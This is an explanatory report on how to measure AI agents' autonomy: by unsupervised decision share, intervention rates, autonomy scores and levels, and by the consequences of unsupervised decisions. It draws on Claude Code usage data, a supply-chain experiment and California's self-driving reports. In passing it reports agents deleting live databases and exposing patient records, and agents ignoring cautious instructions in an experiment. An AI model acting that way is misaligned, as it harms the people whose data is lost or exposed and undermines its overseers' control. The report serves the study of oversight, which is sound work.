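# Measuring the autonomy of AI decision systems by how often they decide alone and by what those decisions can do

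## What it means for an AI system to decide without supervision

Many organisations now use artificial intelligence to make decisions that employees used to make, such as whether a card payment goes through, which customer message a clerk should read first, or how to fix a fault in a program. In some of these systems a person approves each decision before it takes effect, while in others the decision takes effect at once and a person reviews it later or never. People usually call this difference autonomy. Managers, auditors and regulators want to measure it because the result affects how hard they test a system, how many reviewers they pay for and whether they let the system do more by itself.

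We can measure an AI system's autonomy by how often it decides without a person, or by how much harm those decisions could do. A system can score high on either measure and low on the other. For example, a system that nearly always decides alone may have little power to do harm.

An AI decision system is software that uses AI to decide a case or take an action, such as approving a loan or editing a file. In this report, an agent is an AI decision system that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a payment interface, over several steps. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the research and found no standard definition of the term, and OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, stress different properties when they describe agents.

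It can be hard to identify which step in a process is the decision. Suppose software scores a loan applicant and a bank employee then signs the letter of refusal. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper on the causal role of people in automated processes, cites a ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA in which the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A count based on signatures would instead attribute the refusal to the employee.

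A decision is unsupervised if it takes effect without a person approving it first, even if someone is watching the system on a screen. A system's unsupervised share is the number of unsupervised decisions it makes in a period divided by the total number of decisions it makes in that period.

### Autonomy, capability and authority

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "decision autonomy" in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*. They define it as a system's ability to implement decisions without human oversight, and they find a similar idea in the EU's AI Act. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has the most practical definition, in which an agent with high autonomy makes and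 carries out decisions by itself, while one with low autonomy often pauses for approval.

An agent's autonomy is separate from its capability, meaning how well it performs, though people often confuse the two. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate each agent once for what it can do and once for what the organisation allows it to do. They compare the difference to an employee who could easily do a job alone but still has to ask a manager first. The capability rating limits the permitted level but doesn't determine it. A data engineering agent in use at the company scored high on capability but got a lower permitted level because of the risks, the difficulty of undoing its actions and the state of the organisation around it. Conversely, Feng and colleagues observe that a fairly weak agent can run by itself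 if its tasks are simple enough.

Usage data suggest the same gap. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that about 99.9% of uninterrupted stretches of work by Claude Code, the company's programming agent, ended within roughly 42 minutes. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, one of the underlying models, could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The comparison is loose because the first figure is machine running time and the second is human working time, but Anthropic concludes that users gave these models less latitude than the models could handle.

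A system's authority is what it is permitted to do, which may be less than what it is able to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that can put together a valid order to a stockbroker but is not permitted to place orders. Telling the agent in its instructions that it is only a researcher influences what it proposes, but enforcing that limit requires something outside the model to block the trade.

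Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its ability to affect things. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run in the background all day, processing large volumes of sums with nobody checking. It is highly autonomous but can affect almost nothing. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback is less autonomous but can affect much more.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) offers a rival definition, under which an agent is autonomous only if nobody retains authority over it. A self-driving car whose owner picks the destination and can override the trip would then be merely "delegated". This definition is coherent and may help determine who is responsible for an agent's conduct. But it is of little use for measuring autonomy, because nearly every system that a bank or hospital runs would count as delegated, whether a person checks all of its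 decisions or none.

On the more common definition, autonomy is a property of a deployment rather than a model. Anthropic says of its own products that the user's habits and the product's settings change how independently an agent works, even when the model stays the same.

### Four forms of supervision

A bank that uses an AI system to decide on loan applications could supervise it in four ways. An officer could approve each decision before it goes out. An officer could watch decisions as the system makes them, with a button to interrupt it. Someone could review every decision afterwards, say the next morning. Or someone could review a sample, perhaps one case in twenty.

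Approval differs from the other arrangements in what happens when the person does nothing. If the officer has to approve each loan and goes to lunch, no loans go out, whereas under any of the other arrangements they go out as usual. Baum and Laux describe this as the difference between a gate, a step without which the process cannot produce a decision, and a switch, which lets a person redirect a process that otherwise runs to its end.

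Approval beforehand is the only form of oversight that routinely stops errors before they take effect, and it works only if the officer reads the file, which can't be assumed. Live monitoring sometimes stops errors in time. If the system announces a loan and waits ten minutes for a veto, an alert officer can catch a bad one, but the loan goes through by default if the officer is distracted. Some decisions leave no time for a veto. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's automatic emergency braking, which is over before a driver could intervene. Live monitoring more reliably stops an agent that has begun to go wrong from continuing.

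Reviewing a decision after the system has acted on it can't prevent that decision, but it can lead to a repair, where possible, and change how the system behaves next time. Reviewing only a sample has the same limit and also misses most errors, because a reviewer who reads one case in twenty will come across about one error in twenty. A random sample can still be used to estimate how often the system is wrong, with less work than reviewing every case. That estimate is important when someone proposes to give the system more autonomy.

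Baum and Laux's criterion is whether a person can step in before the output takes effect. If the bank holds the day's loans until an officer has reviewed the batch at five o'clock, the officer is approving them beforehand, even if hours have passed since the system produced its decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also identifies the period before the output takes effect as critical in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

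People also supervise AI systems before there is any decision to check. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, found four kinds of supervisory work: setting limits and instructions in advance, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its output. The first two shape which decisions will arise. For example, a rule that the system may never lend more than $50,000 may sharply cut possible losses, but it does not change the share of decisions made without supervision if the system still decides the smaller loans alone.

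### What to count

The share of decisions an agent makes alone depends on what counts as one decision, and there is no settled way to count them. An agent that fixes a software fault may read forty files, edit three and run a test, which could count as one decision or forty-four. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They leave the question open, but suggest that the answer may depend on what kind of actions need approval.

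Anthropic's figures, from late 2025 and early 2026, show how much hangs on this. The company used several units:

- Per tool call, meaning a single use of a tool by an agent, 73% of calls in a sample of nearly a million appeared to have a person involved in some way. This is an upper bound, because the AI classifier that did the labelling sometimes saw a person where there was none.
- Per turn, meaning one stretch of work by Claude Code before it stops, newer users interrupted about 5% of the time and experienced users about 9%.
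- Per session, newer users let the agent run with no manual approvals about 20% of the time. For users with 750 sessions behind them the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users supervised more when measured by interruptions per turn, but much less when measured by approvals per session. Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which seems plausible, though experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. On the strict definition, every decision in a fully auto-approved session is unsupervised, however often the user interrupts. Interruptions count instead towards the intervention rate, which is how often a person stops, corrects or takes over from a system, per decision, session or mile. None of Anthropic's percentages measures the unsupervised share of decisions, and the 73% figure shows only that a person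 was involved in some way.

Counting tool calls also gives long jobs more weight. An agent that makes 300 small edits counts 300 times as much as an agent that sends one payment. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample over-represents workflows with many tool calls.

The approval rules of a real system show how the share of unsupervised actions depends on which actions are counted. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which agents help scientists run computing workflows. At its middle setting, an agent can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's own project folders without asking, but it must get confirmation before it submits a workflow. If an agent reads forty logs, edits four project files and submits one workflow in a session, 44 of its 45 actions, or 98%, are unsupervised. For the same session, the share is four out of five, or 80%, if reading is excluded,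 and zero if only submissions are counted.

One response is to count only the decisions that matter. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents for chemistry, suggests a human-intervention rate of this sort:

$$R_H = \frac{N_{\text{gate}}}{N_{\text{decision}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{gate}}$ is the number of points at which a person must act, and $N_{\text{decision}}$ is the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. Counting only consequential decisions keeps a thousand log entries from outweighing one experiment. But somebody first has to judge which decisions are consequential, so what looks like a pure measure of frequency also depends on a view about stakes.

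Probably no single unit for counting decisions suits every purpose. For a system that handles cases, the case is a natural choice because it is what the customer or patient experiences. A loan application then counts as one decision, however many records the software retrieved.

### Levels and roles

Engineers ranked autonomy in levels long before anyone had usage logs of this kind. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The scale's ten levels run from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

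Baum and Laux find a break between levels 5 and 6 of the later version of the scale, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published that same year. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion and goes ahead if they don't. This single step on a ten-level scale moves every decision the system makes from supervised to unsupervised, because the person no longer has to approve a decision before it takes effect.

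Feng and colleagues instead base their levels on the user's role. They illustrate the levels with one agent that has the same tools throughout and is asked each time to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

1. As an operator, the user plans and runs the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on demand.
2. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan, splits the work with it and can take over any part.
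3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback and preferences while the agent does the planning and most of the work.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a signature on a consequential action.
5. As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of thirty deployed agents, uses these roles to place chat assistants at levels 1 to 3. Six business platforms often reach levels 3 to 5 once a customer has set them up, starting work when an email arrives or a database changes and running the task with nobody involved.

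Levels are easy to understand and may be enough for a first conversation about a system, but the same number means different things in different schemes. At level 3 in Feng and colleagues' scheme, the agent consults its user as it works. At level 3 in Zheng and colleagues' scheme, people supervise the agent, and its actions need a safeguard, such as approval or a way to reverse them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a third tier at which the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure.

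An autonomy level also doesn't measure how much is at stake in a decision. Hsu and colleagues put a loan agent that pauses before each change to a bank's records at tier 2, and a system that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds at tier 4. They are right to record separately what each agent may do. Considering only the actions involved, they rate a fully autonomous agent that can only read data as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

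### Two bank systems

In a hypothetical example, a bank runs two AI decision systems that each make 10,000 decisions a month. System A sorts incoming messages, and System B approves business loans. The consequence of a decision is the harm or loss that follows if it is wrong, including how hard it is to reverse. Here, consequence is the money lost per error. The expected unsupervised loss is the number of unsupervised decisions multiplied by the chance that one is wrong and by the loss per error.

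| | System A (messages) | System B (business loans) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per month | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Unsupervised decisions | 9,800 | 2,000 |
| Unsupervised share | 98% | 20% |
| Chance that one is wrong | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected errors per month | 196 | 10 |
| Loss per error | $5 | $20,000 |
| Expected unsupervised loss | $980 | $200,000 |

System A is almost five times as autonomous as System B when measured by the share of decisions each makes without supervision. It also makes four times as many mistakes per decision. But System B's expected loss is about 200 times as large as System A's, and all of it comes from ten bad loans.

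The reversal doesn't depend on the exact numbers. For the two systems' losses to match, a misfiled message would have to cost about $1,020 instead of $5, or System B would have to get only about one in 41,000 of its unsupervised loan decisions wrong instead of one in 200. If the bank can afford one more reviewer, ranking by unsupervised share would put the reviewer on the message system, while ranking by expected loss would put the reviewer on the loans. The dispute over measuring autonomy is about which ranking to use, or how to use both.

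## Measuring by the share of decisions made without a person

A bank with a new loan system would know how many loans went out and how many an officer approved first, because its software records both. It wouldn't know that one unsupervised loan in 200 goes wrong, or that each bad one costs $20,000. If the bank in the example ranked its two systems by unsupervised share, it would assign the spare reviewer to the message system. That looks like a mistake when the loans stand to lose 200 times as much, but this comparison depends on loss figures that the example assumed.

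The main attraction of counting is that software can log approvals, interruptions and overrides as they happen, and two auditors who apply the same counting rule to the same log should get the same answer. They don't need to predict how much harm a wrong decision would do. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* that autonomy levels lack this advantage. An assessor has to judge which level fits, the levels are too coarse to register small differences, and a rating made during development can't track the system once it is running.

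Counts can also reveal drift, a gradual change in how independently a system works. A developer can tune an agent until its autonomy falls within a chosen range, but Trumpler and colleagues point out that it may not stay there, because language models behave somewhat randomly, their surroundings change and new kinds of task turn up.

Because the events are common, counting them can reveal drift quickly. Suppose an insurer's system handles 1,000 claims a week and refers 20% of them to a person. If the referral rate falls to 14% one week, that drop is nearly five times the standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. It is very unlikely to be chance, and a manager can investigate straight away. If the manager instead waits for serious errors, which happen once in 10,000 claims, a change is much harder to detect. Even if the error rate doubles, the insurer will see one every five weeks instead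 of one every ten, and the manager would need about a year of data to distinguish that from bad luck.

The drop in referrals might be harmless. The system may have got better at handling claims, or someone may have changed a threshold. The count can't show the cause, but it gives the manager a reason to investigate.

### The Autonomy Score

Trumpler and colleagues study supply chains, where companies are starting to let agents order stock and negotiate with suppliers. Their unit is the task. A person may assign a task to the agent, or the agent may create one itself by breaking a broad goal into steps. The Initiative Rate is the share of tasks that the agent created, and the Consultation Rate is the share for which it sought information, preferences or approval from someone else:

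$$IR = \frac{N_I}{N} \qquad CR = \frac{N_C}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $N_I$ the number that the agent created and $N_C$ the number that involved a consultation. The Autonomy Score combines the two rates:

$$AS = w_1 \cdot IR + w_2 \cdot (1 - CR), \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ can't be negative, so the score always lies between 0 and 1.

A hypothetical purchasing agent works through 40 tasks in a week. Staff assigned 30 of them and the agent created the other 10. It consulted someone about 4 of the 40. Its Initiative Rate is 10/40, or 0.25, and its Consultation Rate is 4/40, or 0.10. With equal weights, its Autonomy Score is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.575. A planning agent at the same company also has 40 tasks, but it created 36 of them and consulted someone about 24.

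| | Purchasing agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative Rate | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Consultation Rate | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Autonomy Score, equal weights | 0.575 | 0.65 |
| Autonomy Score, $w_1$ = 0.2 and $w_2$ = 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

With equal weights, the planning agent is more autonomous. If the company cares more about consultation and raises $w_2$ to 0.8, the purchasing agent scores much higher than the planning agent. Trumpler and colleagues intend the weights to vary in this way, with more emphasis on outside control where safety or regulation requires it. A company can reasonably choose its own weights to track one system over time, as long as it keeps them fixed. Comparing scores from two companies means little unless both used the same weights.

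The term $1 - CR$ is close to the unsupervised share, but the two differ because a consultation needn't be an approval. An agent that asks which supplier its user prefers and then places the order without showing it to anyone has consulted the user but still made an unsupervised decision.

The Initiative Rate instead measures who thought of the task. An agent that creates all its own tasks and gets approval for every one scores 0.5 when the two rates are weighted equally, even though its unsupervised share is zero. The Consultation Rate by itself is a better measure of how often a system decides alone. Initiative is still worth recording, because a person who approves each step of an agent's plan may have had little say in the plan.

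### The beer game experiment

Trumpler and colleagues tested how the score relates to performance by having AI agents play the beer distribution game, a classic stock-management exercise. The game has a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer. Each orders beer from the one before it in the chain, and only the retailer sees customer demand. In this version, an order took at least four weeks to arrive, each unit in stock cost €1, and each unit of unmet demand cost €2. The delays tend to produce the bullwhip effect, in which modest changes in customer demand grow into large swings in orders further up the chain.

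A language model ran each of the four companies for ten simulated weeks. Trumpler and colleagues wrote five versions of its instructions. In the first, the user was in charge of every decision, and in the fifth, the model was to operate independently while the user only watched. They varied the instructions for one company at a time and kept the other three at the middle version. They ran each combination of company and version twelve times, for a total of 240 runs.

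The scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97, but most were high, with a mean of 0.83. So even agents given cautious instructions often did not act cautiously. This is less surprising given that the instructions only encouraged agents to use the consultation tool and did not require it.

Trumpler and colleagues then fitted a straight line for each company, relating its costs to its Autonomy Score:

| Company | Mean cost | Change in cost as the score rises from 0 to 1 | p-value |
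|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | €308 | −€196 | 0.167 |
| Distributor | €211 | −€211 | 0.028 |
| Wholesaler | €190 | +€60 | 0.573 |
| Retailer | €157 | +€68 | 0.018 |

The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this steep if cost and score were unrelated. Higher autonomy went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, while the other two slopes could easily be due to chance. When Trumpler and colleagues pooled the data, the slope rose by about €110 with each step towards the customer (p = 0.015). They suggest that companies far from the customer face more uncertainty and gain more from an agent that plans for itself. They advise businesses to allow more autonomy at those companies and less at companies near the customer.

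The evidence for that advice is thin. With four separate tests, a careful statistician might ask for p-values below 0.0125, and none of the four is that low. The experimenters also controlled only the instructions, while the lines relate costs to the score each agent ended up with. An agent whose stock is already in trouble may ask for help more often, which would lower its score in the runs where costs are high and make autonomy look beneficial even if it had no effect. The agents also performed poorly. Their instructions set a service target of at least 95%, but the retailer met only 29% of demand on average.

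Trumpler and colleagues had the simulated user approve every request so that they could count consultations without the answers changing what the agents did. As a result, no consultation stopped a bad order. A real purchasing manager would sometimes say no, so the experiment can't show whether asking a person is worth the effort.

The experiment does support the narrower point that how often an agent acts alone is a poor guide to how well it acts. Trumpler and colleagues also warn against reading the score as a measure of an agent's intelligence or the quality of its decisions. They present it as a way to keep the agent's independence within limits the company has chosen.

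### What the Claude Code logs show

The most detailed counts from real use come from Anthropic's study of Claude Code, which could follow whole sessions because the company runs the product. The study measured turns in elapsed time. Half lasted less than about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

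Anthropic noticed that the rise was smooth, whereas it should have jumped with each new model release if better models were the whole explanation. The company suggests that regular users were also coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work, while the product improved. After mid-January the figure fell somewhat. One possible reason is that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February. Another is that people returning from the holidays moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

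Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is a rough proxy for autonomy. An agent appears less autonomous by this measure if it runs on a faster model or splits a job among several subagents working at once, because the same job then takes less time.

Experienced users skipped manual approvals in about twice as many sessions as newer users, but they also interrupted nearly twice as often per turn. If greater trust had simply made them neglect supervision, we might expect them to interrupt less.

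Users can interrupt more often even as they let more actions run without approval, because approving and interrupting are partly substitutes. A new user sees each action before it happens and can reject a bad one, so rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user who has switched approvals off can only stop a bad action by interrupting.

The switch to auto-approval probably explains only part of the rise in interruptions. Suppose users interrupt at one fixed rate in auto-approved sessions and at another in the rest, and all sessions have about the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% purely because auto-approval went from 20% to 40% of sessions, users would have to interrupt 21% of auto-approved turns and only 1% of the others, which is a very wide gap. Besides harder tasks, Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have a better sense of when to step in. The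 company also notes that Claude Code requires approvals by default, so some of the apparent growth in trust may just be users gradually changing the default.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Treating the intervention rate as an error rate would therefore count interruptions by satisfied users as errors.

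An intervention rate also omits the times when the agent stops to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Trumpler and colleagues' formula would count those questions as consultations, which would lower the score. Measured by intervention rate, however, an agent that asks good questions can look more autonomous than one that keeps making mistakes until someone stops it.

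In a sample of tool calls by Anthropic's business customers, people appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One possible reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic also suspects that experienced users, who supervise less closely, account for a disproportionate share of complex tasks. An average across all the calls would not show that people were less involved in the harder work.

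These figures are old for this field. A later Anthropic study builds on the same measures and covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and it focuses on whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work.

### Counts from inside the AI laboratories

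AI developers have begun to report on how they use AI in their own research, where the worry is that AI systems might come to build their successors with little human involvement. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It finds that some parts of the work are becoming automated but people remain involved.

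An engineer can be involved in a code change by writing one line of instructions or by rewriting half of it. The unsupervised share depends on whether somebody approves each change before it goes into use, so we can't work it out just from knowing that people remain involved.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*). This figure is a success rate, so an agent that works alone for three hours and gets nowhere lowers it, even though the agent acted autonomously throughout. The result also depends heavily on the kind of task. The agents managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. The 46% is therefore a poor guide to how much of its research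 OpenAI leaves to its agents.

### California's disengagement reports

California had by then been collecting similar data on self-driving cars for about a decade. Companies testing them on public roads had to report every year how far the cars had driven and how often they disengaged. A disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because the test driver had to take control for safety. Dividing disengagements by miles driven gives an intervention rate, which newspapers and investors often used to rank the companies.

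Permit holders logged more than 9 million test miles in the twelve months to the end of November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles. A mile is a better unit than a task because nobody can improve their figures by dividing miles into smaller units.

Even so, the rates were hard to compare, mostly because somebody has to decide whether safety required the driver to take over. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles, and each company's test drivers take control 50 times. The first company reports all 50, or one every 2,000 miles. The second replays each incident in a simulator, concludes that the car would have coped in 45 cases and reports the other five, or one every 20,000 miles. The second company looks ten times better, though it may have applied the definition honestly.

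The companies also tested on different roads. A company that tests in the middle of San Francisco meets more cyclists and double-parked vans in a day than one that tests on quiet suburban streets, so its drivers will take over more often even if its software is equally good. A company could lower its published rate by choosing easier routes or by telling its drivers to be less cautious, though less caution would make the testing more dangerous.

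The reports also left out testing in simulation, and the DMV didn't require them for cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows a company to run a service for the public. A company's most independent cars could therefore drop out of the count once they finished testing. A takeover rate is also a poor measure for these cars, because a car with nobody at the wheel has no driver to take over.

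The DMV has since proposed replacing disengagement reports with information more directly related to safety, such as the notices police issue when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. It adopted its new regulations on April 28, 2026. A background paper for a California State Assembly hearing (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018. The regulations appear to have kept the change in reporting, since the summary in the Los Angeles Times' *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) mentions hard-braking events and vehicle immobilizations, in which a car gets stuck. Some of the rules applied at once and others take effect in phases, according to CDLLife's *California’s new AV rules give police power to cite driverless vehicles*.

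California still counts events, but it now focuses more on what the car did on the road and less on how often a person stepped in. A hard-braking event is as easy to log as a disengagement, and it can happen whether or not anyone is in the car.

### Splitting tasks

A mile is a fixed length, but most units in software can be split into smaller ones, which is a serious objection to counting them. The Autonomy Score has this problem. Suppose an agent receives three goals from its user, breaks them into 12 tasks and asks the user three questions. Counting the goals, there are 15 tasks, so the Initiative Rate is 0.80 and the Consultation Rate is 0.20, which gives a score of 0.80 with equal weights. A new version of the agent plans in more detail, breaking the same goals into 57 tasks, but asks the same three questions. With 60 tasks in all, the Initiative Rate rises to 0.95, the Consultation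 Rate falls to 0.05 and the score rises to 0.95.

Under Trumpler and colleagues' method, the agent writes much of its own task list. A software update can therefore change the score even if nobody has cheated, the user supervises exactly as much as before, and nothing the company cares about has changed. A company that wanted to look more cautious or more advanced could also easily instruct its agent to write longer or shorter lists.

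A defender of counting can reply that the organisation should count units the agent doesn't control, such as insurance claims or loan applications. For work that doesn't come in cases, the organisation can run the old and new versions on the same jobs and check how much of the change in the score is spurious.

This works well enough for watching one system over time, but it is less useful for comparing systems, because people choose units to suit their own purposes. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, another analysis of Claude Code, sorts agents by the length of their turns and by human involvement, without trying to define autonomy. When it looks at supervision, it combines turns into sessions because its productivity data fit sessions better. That is sensible for its purpose, but a company that counted by turn would get a different result for the same work. Even an agreed unit doesn't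 help much if companies can decide what counts as an intervention, as California found.

### What a falling intervention rate means

The harder objection is that people may step in less because the system makes fewer mistakes or because they notice fewer of them, and we can't tell which from the number of interventions. From August to December 2025, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic's own staff fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent could have made 39% fewer mistakes under the same scrutiny, or it could have made as many as before while its users noticed 39% fewer.

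Anthropic responds by also looking at results. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled, which suggests that people intervened less because there was less to correct. This evidence is decent but has two weaknesses. Claude itself judged whether each session had succeeded. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure is an average for all sessions, so people could have paid less attention to routine work without the comparison showing it.

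Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, looked for inattention directly by following 669 developers in 103 software projects before and after agents began contributing code. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, which is consistent with complacency, but they changed in the same way among a control group of 228 developers in projects with no agent activity. Developers who worked with agents did somewhat more testing, and their descriptions of proposed changes grew by 77%.

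Awan's result suggests that agents didn't make the reviewers careless. It also gives a reason to doubt the intervention rate. If reviewers everywhere are becoming more permissive, the rate will fall for every system they review, including those that haven't improved. A company without a control group would probably attribute the fall to better software.

The quality of the work that people accept also matters. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) compared 6,774 changes by five coding agents, all accepted by popular open-source projects, with 5,044 changes by people in the same projects over the same period. The odds that an accepted change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. The comparison doesn't account for how serious each fault was, so those fixes could be trivial. But acceptance clearly didn't mean that the agents' work was as sound as the human work in the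 same projects.

Barnett also found that in about 70% of cases, the fix to an agent's change came from the same agent. If an agent makes an error and then repairs it without help, the log contains two decisions where a better agent would have made one. When neither decision needed approval, the unsupervised share goes up, so an agent could appear more independent partly because it fixes its own mistakes.

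The defenders' best reply is that someone can check a random sample of the decisions that nobody interrupted. If an insurer's referral rate has fallen and an experienced adjuster finds no more errors than before among 200 unreferred claims, the fall is probably an improvement, at least for errors common enough to turn up in a sample of that size. If the adjuster finds more, either someone has stopped paying attention or the system has stopped referring claims that it should. This check doesn't depend on the everyday reviewers having been alert, though how reliably nominal reviewers notice errors is a separate problem. The check takes the adjuster's time, and the insurer still has to decide which errors matter.

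## Measuring by the consequences of unsupervised decisions

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions a month for a bank, of which 999 are about meeting reminders and one is about a $50,000 loan. If the system sends the reminders alone and an officer approves the loan, 99.9% of its decisions are unsupervised. If the officer checks every reminder and the system decides on the loan alone, the share is 0.1%. The second arrangement is riskier, but a plain count of unsupervised decisions makes it look almost a thousand times more cautious.

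The main argument for weighing decisions by their consequences is that people supervise AI systems to prevent harm, so a measure that helps them decide where to supervise should depend on what a system can change. *Max Autonomy*, an early forum post, already suggested estimating the autonomy of software by the money or lives at stake and by how long it takes a person to step in and object.

Weighing decisions by their consequences also keeps task splitting from inflating the measure. If an agent makes a $10,000 payment in 30 steps instead of three, the number of decisions rises tenfold, but the bank still stands to lose $10,000.

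Some researchers, including Feng and colleagues and Stein (2026), would call this a measure of risk and use the word autonomy for something else. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein holds that autonomy depends on how people configure an agent, not on which tools it has. Their usage is clearer, but a manager still needs to know which system could do the most damage.

### What makes an error costly

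The harm from a wrong decision depends mainly on how large the loss is, how many people it affects, how soon someone notices the error and whether anyone can reverse it.

The size of the loss is easiest to state in money, although a wrong decision may instead damage someone's health or leave them without a home. The number of people affected is separate from the number of decisions. A wrong decision on a loan mostly affects one borrower and one bank. If an agent enters the wrong interest rate in a table that the bank uses for all its mortgages, that single decision could affect 100,000 customers.

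Reversibility determines how much of the loss remains after a repair. Suppose a bank's system sends $50,000 to the wrong account. If the bank spends $500 to recover 90% of it, it has lost $5,500. If the payment was in a cryptocurrency and the recipient keeps it, the bank has lost the full $50,000. Money can't repair some harms. Stein cites cases in which agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. An engineer may be able to restore a deleted database from a backup, but can't undo the disclosure of records that people have already seen.

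Speed of detection matters because a faulty system keeps making decisions until someone stops it. In the earlier example of two bank systems, System B approves about 67 business loans a day without supervision, and the bank loses $20,000 on each bad loan. A fault that made every approved loan bad would cost the bank about $4 million if it stopped the system after three days, and about $40 million if it took a month.

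Large losses are often slow to show up. A customer whose message went to the wrong department will probably complain within days, but a bad loan may look fine until the borrower misses a payment months later. By then System B could have approved thousands more.

### What a system may do and what it has done

We can estimate the consequences of a system's decisions from what it is permitted to do or from the harm it has already caused, and the two estimates can differ greatly. If System B may lend up to $50,000 at a time, its 2,000 unsupervised loans put as much as $100 million at risk each month. Its expected loss is $200,000, and its actual loss last month might have been $140,000 or nothing.

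The $100 million is a ceiling that the bank can calculate before the system makes any decisions, and it changes only if the bank changes the permission or the volume. But it assumes that every loan is the maximum size and that nobody repays anything. If the bank ranked its systems by ceiling alone, any software with access to the payments account would rank near the top, however reliable it was.

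Actual losses are facts rather than forecasts, but a system that started yesterday has a loss of zero, just like one that has never failed. A bank that waited for losses before adding reviewers would add them too late to prevent those losses.

### A census of agent tools

Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied what agents have permission to do by examining 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. All of the tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers package them in small programs called MCP servers, each of which may contain one tool or dozens.

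Stein had a language model sort the tools into three types:

- Perception tools let an agent read or look something up, for example by searching the internet.
- Reasoning tools help it analyse or plan, as a calculator does.
- Action tools let it change something outside itself, by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone.

Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 81% of them.

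Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months. Among tools from registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%. The main reason was the growing popularity of general tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

These percentages describe downloads rather than how often agents call the tools. A developer might install a tool and never use it, or install it once and have an agent call it a million times. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. The figures were also per server, so Stein counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. They leave out tools that run remotely, and may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The study is good evidence that developers increasingly install tools that can change things, but it doesn't show what share of agents' actions change things, or how many of those actions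 a person approved.

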